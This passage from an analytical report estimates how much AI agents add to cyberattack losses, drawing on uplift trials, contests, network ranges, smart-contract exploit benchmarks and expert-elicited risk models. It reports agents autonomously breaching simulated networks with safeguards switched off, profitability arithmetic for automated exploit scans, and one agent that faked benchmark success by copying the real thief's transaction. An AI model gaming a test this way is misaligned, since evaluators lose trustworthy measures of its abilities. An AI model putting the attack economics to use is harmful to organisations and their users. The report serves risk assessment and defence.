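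Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Criminals who expect a payout may not need the motivation, so the trial may overstate the gain for existing attackers. But help at the start could draw in people who would otherwise have given up, and the trial didn't measure their number, which is a separate risk factor in the loss equation.

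The models' safeguards reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore estimates what people gain from a model with its safeguards on. This is the right estimate for judging a public release, but it would understate the damage from a model whose safeguards attackers could easily remove.

### The same challenges a few months later

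By the time RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, newer AI had made its main result outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and act on the results. Using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges, even with chatbots.

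This retest had no control group, but that matters little when results improved from almost no successes to success on every challenge. The operators were researchers, and it is less clear who else could repeat the result, although they used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process got stuck. One model also saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on a target, so starting from nothing could cost somewhat more.

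A direct test would require giving agents to many novices. Schachner and Wachter (2026) studied one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on exercises from a national competition. This kind of case study can show where a beginner gets stuck, but it can't measure uplift because nobody knows how far the student would have got without the agent.

AI models improve so quickly that any trial's results are hard to apply to current models. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. The institute measures length by how long a human expert would need. At that rate, the length would have roughly quadrupled between August 2025, when the models in RAND's trial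 were current, and the trial's publication. Later models improved faster than the estimate implied.

### Hacking contests and self-selection

Contests attract many more people than trials, but teams choose whether to use AI. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box held a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the 120 teams with AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. With this many teams, luck would explain a difference of only about 9 points either way, so it doesn't account for the 27-point gap. But stronger teams may have been more likely to use an agent, so the gap doesn't measure how much the agents helped.

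Stronger teams may be more likely to use AI agents. At Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, while most of the weaker teams did not, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Some of those 17 teams probably ranked near the top because of their agents. But if strong teams are also more likely to adopt AI, simply comparing teams with and without it overstates how much it helps, because part of the difference comes from skill the people already had.

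The size of the advantage also depends on the measure. In Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing on the 2025 contest, AI teams were 1.4 times as fast overall and 4.1 times as fast among elite teams, and their solve rate was 3.2 times as high. Press accounts differ on who gained most, though they may be describing different measures. Help Net Security reports that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams, whereas IT Brief New Zealand describes weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. A team's rank depends partly on how much AI helped it, so teams with the same rank may have started with different levels of skill.

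### AI agents and professionals on a live network

Researchers can also compare an AI agent with the experts it might replace. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They scored every valid security flaw by how severe it was and how technically difficult it was to find and use.

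The best version of ARTEMIS, an agent the team built, came second overall with 95.2 points. The top professional scored 111.4 and the lowest 25.4. ARTEMIS reported 11 flaws, nine of which were real, while most of the professionals made no false reports. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore buy more than three times as many hours of work, which would matter most for groups that can't find or afford enough skilled people.

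The software around a model greatly affected its score on the live network. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's own Codex software and 19.4 in a research agent called CyAgent. But on Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 did about equally well in ARTEMIS and CyAgent, solving 48.6% and 45.9%. An evaluator who used only Cybench would therefore have missed most of the difference, and would have greatly underestimated what GPT-5 could do by testing it on the live network only with CyAgent.

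These scores don't convert easily into a chance of success. All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them administrator-level access to a system. If an attacker needs only one way in, all ten succeeded, and the gap between the best and worst scores overstates the difference in the damage they could do. The network's IT staff also knew about the test and were watching for disruption, whereas a criminal would face staff trying to stop the attack.

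### Agents on simulated networks

Researchers can run an agent on a simulated network, called a cyber range, without endangering real users. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that the AI Security Institute built to resemble a small, poorly defended company. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had access to them.

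Within eight months, models could handle a much harder range. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

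Even the smallest category of operation on RAND's scale, one person with up to $1,000, could afford 20 runs at that price. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result applies to attackers who could defeat those safeguards or had an equally capable model without them. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

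The model succeeded in all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, which implies a true success rate of at least about 74% on that network, at the usual 95% confidence level. This range accounts only for chance variation between runs. It doesn't indicate how many real companies the model could break into, because all 12 runs had the same target.

The difficulty of the target also affects how much better one model looks than another. The success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation firm Irregular, reports average success rates of 94% and 100% for the same two models on the firm's own network simulations. Both models do well on an easy test and both would fail a very hard one, so the gap between them is widest somewhere in the middle. A ratio from any one test can be used directly in the loss equation only if real targets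 are about as difficult as the test.

AI companies make similar comparisons before a release. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) combined studies involving human experts with automated tests, including 40 hacking exercises. It compared the new model's automated results with those of its predecessor, Nova Pro, rather than with a world without AI. The automated tests counted only exercises that a model solved in a single response. Attackers can keep trying, so this score is likely to understate their chance of success.

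### From exercises to real attacks

Most of these tests leave out active defence. The AI Security Institute says its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software and didn't penalise models for setting off alerts. A security team lowers every attacker's chance of success, but this changes the ratio only if the team catches some attackers more often than others.

Suppose attackers complete an exercise 20% of the time without AI and 90% of the time with it, a ratio of 4.5. If a company's security team stops 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the success rates fall to 1% and 4.5%, and the ratio is still 4.5. But if AI agents are easier to notice and the team stops 99% of their attacks, the agents' success rate falls to 0.9% and AI gives no advantage.

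AI models seem to be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other skills. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets, although Irregular still judged that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests would be more expensive, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

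Volunteers in a trial also have only a few hours and a fixed task, whereas a criminal can spend weeks on an attack and abandon a difficult target for an easier one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month. An eight-hour exercise could not measure a campaign like that. AI's effect could be larger than in a trial if a persistent attacker learns to use the model well, or smaller if the attacker would eventually have succeeded without it.

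Each kind of experiment informs only part of the loss equation:

| Experiment | Comparison | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial (Aguirre and colleagues) | People without AI | Chance of success, and time per attempt |
| Phishing experiment (Heiding and colleagues) | Generic emails and experts' emails | Chance of success at one early step, and cost per attempt |
| Agents on a live network (Lin and colleagues) | Paid professionals | Skill and cost per hour of work |
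| Agents on a simulated network (AI Security Institute) | Earlier models | Chance of success without active defenders |
| Hacking contest (Hack The Box) | Teams that chose not to use AI | Speed and success, mixed with differences in skill |

Attackers can make more attempts when each one is cheaper or faster, but they won't necessarily do so. If a gang spends most of its time negotiating ransoms, halving the time it needs to break in won't double its attacks. No trial measures how many people would attack, how often, or what their victims would lose.

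These missing factors can matter more than the success rate, which trials measure best. In the first section's example, the higher success rate alone added $5 million a year in damage. If AI also doubled the number of attackers, it would add $20 million a year, but even a perfect trial would give the same result in both cases.

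## Can a model's test results be priced directly?

The experiments above measure success rates and speed, and converting those into dollars takes a separate estimate of losses. Some newer tests seem to avoid that step because they score a model in money. But a single software flaw has at least four prices, and the tests don't all use the same one. In an invented example, a flaw in a hospital's patient-record software could have all of these prices at once:

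| Price | What determines it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for reporting the flaw | The software owner's budget and its view of the flaw | $5,000 |
| Market price of a working exploit | What buyers expect to gain, and how reliably the exploit works | $100,000 |
| Attacker's takings | What the attacker can steal or extort, and then spend | $1 million |
| Victim's loss | Takings plus repairs, lost income and other harm | $10 million |

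The victim's loss is 2,000 times the reward, and it is the only one of these prices that corresponds to damage per success in the loss equation. None of the tests below measures it fully. None uses the market price either, although criminals and governments do buy exploits (ready-made means of using a flaw).

### Tests that count rewards

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 real software systems with 40 known flaws. The systems' owners had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each flaw. Each flaw has three tasks. In Detect, an AI agent gets the code with no hint about the flaw. It has to find a flaw and prove it exists with an attack that works on the current version but fails on a repaired one. In Exploit, the agent gets a description of the flaw and has to carry out a specified attack. In Patch, it has to repair the flaw without breaking the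 software.

Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. The best at detection, OpenAI's Codex software with the o3 model, found five of the 40 flaws. The rewards for those five came to $3,720, and the computing cost about $123. The best agents repaired 90% of the flaws, for rewards of up to $14,422. The top success rate on Exploit, the task most like a crime, was 67.5%. It is the only task that Zhang and colleagues put no dollar value on, because the harm from an attack is harder to quantify.

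The study also reports that agents completed $9,700 worth of Detect tasks. This figure is the sum of all eight agents' scores, so a flaw that three agents found counts three times. Even without double counting, rewards are a poor measure of harm. If every software company doubled its rewards, every model's score would double without any change in the damage it could do.

EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, also counts rewards. It tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital currency on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), the benchmark contains 117 serious flaws from 40 security audits, most of them open competitions. The detection score includes the rewards the auditors earned. MEXC's *OpenAI EVMbench Results* (2026) gives the top three totals as $37,824 for Claude Opus 4.6, $31,623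 for GPT-5.2 and $25,112 for Gemini 3 Pro.

In a separate test, agents try to drain the money from a contract. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, while GPT-5, a model about six months older, scored 33.3%. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* reports slightly different figures for the launch version, which had 120 flaws and a top score of 72.2%. Only 24 of those flaws were in the theft test, so the top score has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way. The thefts have no dollar value because they take place on a fresh private blockchain, not a copy of a real one.

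An owner may even pay a reward for the report of a flaw that would do no damage. The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of EVMbench and judged that at least four flaws listed as high severity can't be exploited, so they could cause no loss.

### Tests that count simulated thefts

SCONE-bench measures how much money an AI agent can steal from smart contracts. Xiao, Killian and colleagues published it in December 2025 as part of a research programme with Anthropic. They collected 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each one, they gave an agent an hour to steal what it could from a copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. They measured the gain in the blockchain's own currency, such as ether, and converted it to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

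In testing, ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million. Some models' training data may have included descriptions of the older thefts, so the results are more useful for the 34 contracts that thieves exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for at most $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each.

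A dollar score can distinguish between results that a success rate would count as equal. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it went on to look for other places with the same flaw. But that contract supplied almost all of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million total, so a slightly different selection of contracts could have produced a very different score.

The newest SCONE-bench scores are much higher. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 thefts reported since January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. They calculate that the amount taken has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.3 months in the December study.

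The 12 new contracts yielded $2.9 million each on average, compared with about $240,000 for the earlier 19. Much of that difference could come from how much money the contracts held, so the rise from $4.6 million to $35 million doesn't mean that models became almost eight times as dangerous. The new score is also close to the maximum, because Mythos Preview robbed every contract and a better model could score higher only by taking more from each one.

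*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set, and its results show how unstable dollar totals are. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million from 200 contracts and GPT-5.4 took $25.3 million. Yet their average scores, the share of the real thief's takings that each model matched, were almost identical at 43.7% and 43.3%. In the full collection of 541 thefts, the average theft was $2.1 million and the median $49,000, a ratio of about 43, compared with almost 10 in the FBI complaints that Florêncio and Herley examined. The largest theft, at $513 million, makes up nearly half of the total.

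The design of a test matters as much as the choice of contracts. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, when every tested model had already been released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but no agent completed a profitable theft in 110 attempts, so a dollar score would have been zero. In SCONE-bench, Opus 4.5 had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts. Different test conditions may explain part of the gap, since SCONE-bench agents start with a million units of currency and get eight attempts, while the agents in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* had to obtain the assets for the attack themselves.

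Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes an agent that seemed to succeed in 10 of 20 cases. The agent had looked up the real thief's later transaction and used it as a guide.

### From simulated takings to added damage

Xiao and colleagues call their $4.6 million a "concrete lower bound for the economic harm" that such abilities could enable. It is reasonable evidence of what the models could take, but it isn't a lower bound on added damage. For one contract, and assuming that any thief would take the same amount, the added damage is

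added damage = takings × (chance of theft with the model − chance of theft without it)

Thieves had already robbed every contract in the benchmark and, as far as anyone knows, did so without these models. The chance of theft without the model was therefore 100%, so the model adds no damage on those contracts. The score is useful only as evidence about contracts that nobody has robbed yet.

In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. The researchers took no real money, so later events show what would have happened without a criminal using AI. An anonymous volunteer rescued all the money exposed by the first flaw, about $2,500. Four days after the models found the second flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

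If a criminal had run the same scan and attacked immediately, the theft would have been $3,694 instead of about $1,000, so the added damage would have been about $2,700, roughly a quarter less than the benchmark figure. If the criminal had waited a week, there might have been nothing left to steal. The figure also depends on the date, because the first flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was at risk.

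This race is often short. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, used the timing of past attacks to estimate an agent's chance of success, which was 86% to 89% if it detected a flaw immediately but 6% to 21% if it was a week late. Their simulation assumes only defenders have the agent. If attackers had it too, the outcome would probably depend more on who scanned first, and past timings would no longer be a good guide.

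Takings can also fall far short of the listed value of what a thief steals. Many automated exchanges hold a pool of two currencies and set the price from the ratio between them. Ignoring fees, someone who sells tokens into such a pool receives

proceeds = money in the pool × tokens sold / (tokens in the pool + tokens sold)

Suppose a pool holds $200,000 and 20,000 tokens, so the listed price is $10. A million stolen tokens would be worth $10 million at that price, but selling them all to the pool would bring the thief only about $196,000. The owners' loss is also hard to state, since they couldn't have sold them for $10 million either.

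SCONE-bench largely avoids this error because it counts only what the agent holds in the blockchain's main currency at the end. Gervais and Zhou's test has a similar rule. In one of their cases, the stolen token had no market, so the agent had to find another way to cash out, which brought in $3,885.

Even a careful simulation measures only what one attacker managed to take. Huang and colleagues record that the thief who robbed the SafeMoon contract in 2023 made $8.6 million. Gervais and Zhou's agent got at most $10,339 from the same contract, about 1/830 of that. An estimate based on the agent's result would have badly understated the danger, and one based on the actual theft would have overstated what the agent could do.

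### Whether an attack would pay

Comparing the cost of a run with its yield is a better use of these tests, because it indicates whether criminals would have a reason to attack at all. Most runs find nothing, so the cost has to include the failures. An attack pays only if the average theft exceeds

break-even value = cost per run / (share of targets with a flaw × chance of success)

In Xiao and colleagues' scan, GPT-5 succeeded in two of 2,849 runs. At $1.22 per run, the scan cost $3,476, so each success had to bring in $1,738 to break even. The average theft was $1,847, a profit of $109 per success. With only two successes, the true average revenue from such a scan could plausibly be anywhere from about $450 to $13,000. The result shows that such a scan can roughly cover its costs, but not that it reliably makes money.

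Gervais and Zhou assume that one contract in a thousand has a suitable flaw, and estimate that attackers would profit from thefts of $6,000 or more. The formula gives a similar break-even value for their expensive models, which cost $3.59 per run and succeeded 54.2% of the time: $3.59 / (0.001 × 0.542) is about $6,600. Their cheapest models succeeded only about 15% of the time but cost a cent per run, so they break even at about $65. A weak model can therefore be worth using on small targets that wouldn't cover the cost of a strong one.

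Defenders would need to find flaws worth $60,000 to cover their costs. If their rewards are about a tenth of the money at risk, that would explain the tenfold gap. Defenders who own the money have a stronger incentive because they save all of it.

Benchmarks that start from known flaws overstate how profitable attacks would be. In CyberChainBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at a cost of 37 cents per contract, or $74 for all 200. But every contract had a flaw, and the researchers told the model its location and type. A criminal would have to pay to find the flaws, and that search accounted for most of the cost in Xiao and colleagues' scan.

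The cost of running these attacks is falling. Xiao and colleagues found that the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful theft fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the whole scan fell by the same percentage, the break-even value would drop from $1,738 to about $520, and many more contracts would be worth attacking. That would affect the number of attempts in the loss equation.

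### Hospitals and factories

Test results are easiest to price for digital currency. The code of many contracts is public, researchers can copy the whole system and replay a theft exactly, and what is stolen is already a kind of money. A researcher can also copy a factory's software, but can't measure the cost of a halted production line from the copy. Most of the loss from the Jaguar Land Rover attack seems to have been lost production, which doesn't go to the attacker. At a hospital, the harm would depend on which patients had to wait and how quickly staff could restore the systems.

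The models' skills carry over to other kinds of software better than the dollar figures do. Cheng and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 41 repaired flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and it gained full control of that software in 21 cases. They did not estimate the dollar damage from such attacks, which could affect far more people than a theft from a smart contract.

Running costs measured in tests also carry over to real attacks. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated in November 2026, tests models on 100 simulated web applications without showing them the code. The top model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22, and the lowest cost per solved task was $1.24, which is negligible next to a ransom of even $10,000. Whether an attack on a hospital is profitable therefore depends much more on the costs of negotiating, laundering the money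 and avoiding arrest, which these tests don't measure.

For attacks outside digital currency, a benchmark's success rate is more useful than its dollar score. Murray and colleagues use success rates from BountyBench as an input to risk models that estimate the damage separately.

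## How do risk models turn test scores into dollars?

To convert a benchmark score into dollars, a risk model has to estimate how each factor in the loss equation would change if attackers had an AI system with that score. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published one of the first full attempts to do this for cyberattacks. They described nine kinds of attack, estimated the yearly loss from each without AI, and had human experts and language models estimate how the loss would change if attackers had AI that could pass certain tests. In a companion paper on the method, Murray and colleagues give an example of the claims they hope to support: if a model scores above a certain level, the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion with 90% confidence.

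### Nine scenarios

There are too many possible attacks to model each one, so the team modelled only some combinations of attacker, target and attack type. They favoured common attacks and attacks where they expected AI to help, and dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking power grids.

| Attacker level | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Redirecting invoice payments | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks |
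| OC2 | Stealing data and demanding money | Clinics, law firms, schools |
| OC2 | Stealing login details for resale | Small and medium-sized firms |
| OC3 | Overloading online services | Banks, retailers, telecom companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Firms with 75 to 250 employees |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| OC4 | Power cut | Regional electricity company |
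| OC4 | Power cut | Electricity company serving several US states |
| OC5 | Stealing military designs | Large aerospace and weapons contractor |

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The two ransomware scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, as do the two power-cut scenarios. The team included both sizes to see whether AI would help attackers move on to larger victims.

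### The loss without AI

Murray and colleagues published their full working for one scenario, ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. They had little direct data, so they built each number from several others. To estimate the number of attackers, they assumed that the main ransomware operations had about 700 affiliates, the groups that carry out attacks with an operation's software and share the ransom. About 200 of these would be OC3 groups of roughly ten people each. They then assumed that 40% of the OC3 groups attacked firms of this size, that 40% of those both stole and locked data, and that 29% of the groups still left got in by the route this scenario covers. That left about 10 groups.

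Some of these percentages are doubtful. Several security firms reported that criminals stole data in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though some of those cases may not have involved locked files. Replacing the second 40% with 90% would give about 21 groups and double the estimated loss.

The team estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. A group of ten has enough staff for about 150. Past successes suggest about 350, and the income a group needs to keep its members motivated suggests about 400. The team chose 200 because it trusted the staffing estimate most.

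They estimated the chance of success stage by stage:

| Stage | Chance of success, given success so far |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running the attackers' software | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Finding valuable systems | 85% |
| Spreading to other computers | 65% |
| Gathering data | 90% |
| Staying in contact with the software | 90% |
| Copying the data out | 85% |
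| Locking the files | 80% |
| All nine stages | 6.4% |

Each figure is a conditional probability. The 65%, for example, is the chance that an attacker who has completed the earlier stages then spreads through the network. This matters because an attacker who succeeds at one stage has often found a poorly defended victim. Suppose that half of all firms are well defended and stop 80% of attackers at each of two stages, while the other half stop only 20%. Averaged over all firms, the chance of success at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the true chance of passing both is 34%, because most attackers who pass the first stage are in poorly defended firms.

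Small errors also compound over nine stages. If every figure in the table were 5% too high, the product would be about 55% too high.

The last factor is damage per successful attack. The team assumed that 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, or $165,000 per successful attack, and that recovery costs another $650,000. Ten groups making 200 attempts each a year, with a 6.4% chance of success, carry out 128 successful attacks. At about $0.8 million each, the yearly loss is $102 million.

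As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that all ransomware affiliates together would earn about $600 million a year if they earned as much per person as these ten groups. That is reasonably close to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported for all ransom payments in 2024. The comparison supports the estimate of income per person, but it can't confirm the separate factors behind it, because half as many attempts with twice the chance of success would produce the same income. It also can't confirm the number of groups, which affects the total loss as much as any other factor.

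### Using a test as an indicator

No test directly measures the number of attackers or their victims' losses, so the team looked for tests that could indicate them indirectly. From more than 20 benchmarks, they chose Cybench and BountyBench, partly because AI had not yet solved most of the tasks and partly because they could rank the tasks by difficulty. They ranked Cybench's tasks by how long the fastest human team took on each one. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank its tasks in four ways and combined the rankings.

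The risk model represents an AI system by the hardest task it can complete, and assumes that it can also complete every easier one. Real systems can solve hard tasks while failing easier ones. OpenAI's Codex software with the o3 model had found five of the BountyBench flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st when the team ordered all 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks sum to 113. The team treated the system as able to complete the first 14 tasks, because their ranks sum to 105 and adding the 15th would exceed 113. The system had solved only two of those 14, and the resulting estimate treats it as unable to complete the three harder tasks it had solved.

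The link between a test and a risk factor can also be weak. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate the size of ransoms, although they acknowledge that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet the invoice fraud scenario, which depends on deception, had the largest estimated increase from the AI of late 2025. That estimate seems to come mostly from general knowledge of what AI can do, such as writing personalised emails, rather than from the test scores.

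### Nine experts and two rounds

The team connected the tests to the risk factors through expert elicitation, a structured way to collect numerical judgements. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited agreed to take part. The team used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, compare their reasoning and then answer again. Skilled forecasters led the discussion between the two rounds.

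The team typically asked experts to estimate an attacker's chance of completing one stage if the attacker had AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The ransomware scenario has ten quantities to estimate, each at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to provide about 50 sets of answers. To limit the work, the team didn't ask about stages where attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time. Even so, they used human experts only for the ransomware scenario, one of nine.

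The experts disagreed mainly about factors other than hacking skill. On the number of attackers, some argued that AI can't remove the main barriers to joining a ransomware operation, which include reputation and money. LockBit, a large operation, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without joining an operation, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. On the number of attempts, some thought AI would save groups a lot of technical work, while others doubted that criminals would risk the extra attention from more attacks.

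Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than estimates of probabilities. They also spread further apart as the tasks became harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

The experts' stated confidence did not consistently reflect how much they disagreed. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts with unusual views were about as confident as those near the middle. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the figure without AI. With only nine experts, a mistake like that can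 noticeably change the result.

### From ranges to a distribution of losses

The next step is to turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. For quantities, the team used the PERT distribution, which has a lowest possible value a, a most likely value m and a highest possible value b. Its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The team's estimate of the number of ransomware groups without AI ranges from 1 to 40, with 10 the most likely. If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the mean would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5 groups, which is higher than 10 because the range extends much further above the most likely value than below it. The study treats 1 and 40 as the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the fitted limits are somewhat wider.

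The same calculation gives a mean of about 229 attempts per group and $918,000 in damage per success. With the chance of success still at 6.4%, the expected annual loss is about $182 million, compared with $102 million from multiplying the most likely values. When ranges are lopsided in this way, multiplying best guesses can give a result far below the average outcome.

The team then combined the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random many times and records the results. For each draw, the computer picks one expert, takes a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies them to get one possible yearly loss. Taking all the values from the same expert keeps that person's views together. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success, while another expects no change. The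 first expert's answers give a loss of eight times the baseline and the second's give the baseline itself, so the average is 4.5 times the baseline. Mixing their answers would lower the average to about 3.4 times.

### Language models as simulated experts

Questioning human experts about all nine scenarios would have been slow and expensive, so the team used simulated experts for the other eight. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles, including a network defender, a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst, and asked for the same kinds of estimate. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

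To see how well this worked, the team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario that the humans had assessed. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often much lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

The loss equation multiplies attackers, attempts and damage, so errors in these quantities have a large effect on the total. If the simulated experts' figures were each half of the human experts' figures, the yearly loss would be an eighth as large, and if each were 70% lower, it would be less than 3% as large. The human experts predicted much larger increases in the total loss than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

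The human experts and the simulated experts judged AIs of different ability. To represent the AI of late 2025, the team used a Cybench level of 11 minutes for the human experts and 43 minutes for the simulated ones, measured by how long the hardest task took the fastest human team. The human experts predicted more damage even though the AI they judged was weaker on that benchmark.

The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less damage from AI that could solve harder tasks. This makes little sense, since they were told in the questions that the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could. They may have been responding to how relevant each task seemed to the attack.

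If the human experts are right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. But the human average may be too high, because a few large estimates can raise it sharply. In the human results, the mean was above the 75th percentile, so at least three quarters of the simulated losses were below average. If eight experts expected losses to double and the ninth expected a 50-fold increase, the average would be a more than sevenfold increase, which none of them predicted. Loss surveys have the same weakness when one respondent accounts for much of the total.

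### What the risk models predicted

Murray and colleagues compared attackers without AI to attackers using either the best AI of late 2025 or a hypothetical "saturated" system, which could complete the hardest tasks they had chosen from both benchmarks. With the AI of late 2025, the expected annual loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses were higher still with the saturated system.

The direction of these results isn't surprising, since the team had chosen scenarios in which they expected AI to help. The size of the increases is also very uncertain. For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, the simulated experts' estimates had these ranges:

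| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The upper figure for late 2025 is about 200 times the lower one. The team measures the increase by dividing the average loss with AI by the average loss without it. Comparing the $103 million with the $102 million baseline would wrongly suggest that AI adds almost nothing, because the $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a higher average.

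These ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so they don't give the probability of a single $1 billion incident. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that modelling rare, extreme losses separately would probably be more accurate, and that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed a given amount to an average.

The expected loss fell in two scenarios, the theft of military designs and ransomware attacks on large firms. This may be because the AI of late 2025 could hinder or mislead highly skilled attackers, as the simulated experts argued. It may also be due to a flaw in the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even if the most likely value rises. Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers is 1 to 40, with 10 most likely, and a simulated expert predicts 5 to 17 with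 AI, with 11 most likely. The most likely value rises, but the PERT mean falls from 13.5 to 11.

The same flaw probably affects three of the scenarios in which losses rose. In each, at least one factor appeared to fall for similar reasons, so the estimated increases may be too small.

The pairs of small and large targets didn't show clearly whether AI would lead attackers to choose bigger victims. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of groups attacking small firms but had little effect on the number attacking large ones. For power cuts, AI drew relatively more attackers to the larger company, but successful attacks rose less there than at the smaller one.

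Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for setting priorities, such as which kinds of attack to defend against first. That is sensible, but the ranking of scenarios could also be wrong if the simulated experts' errors differ between scenarios.

### Dividing the increase among the factors

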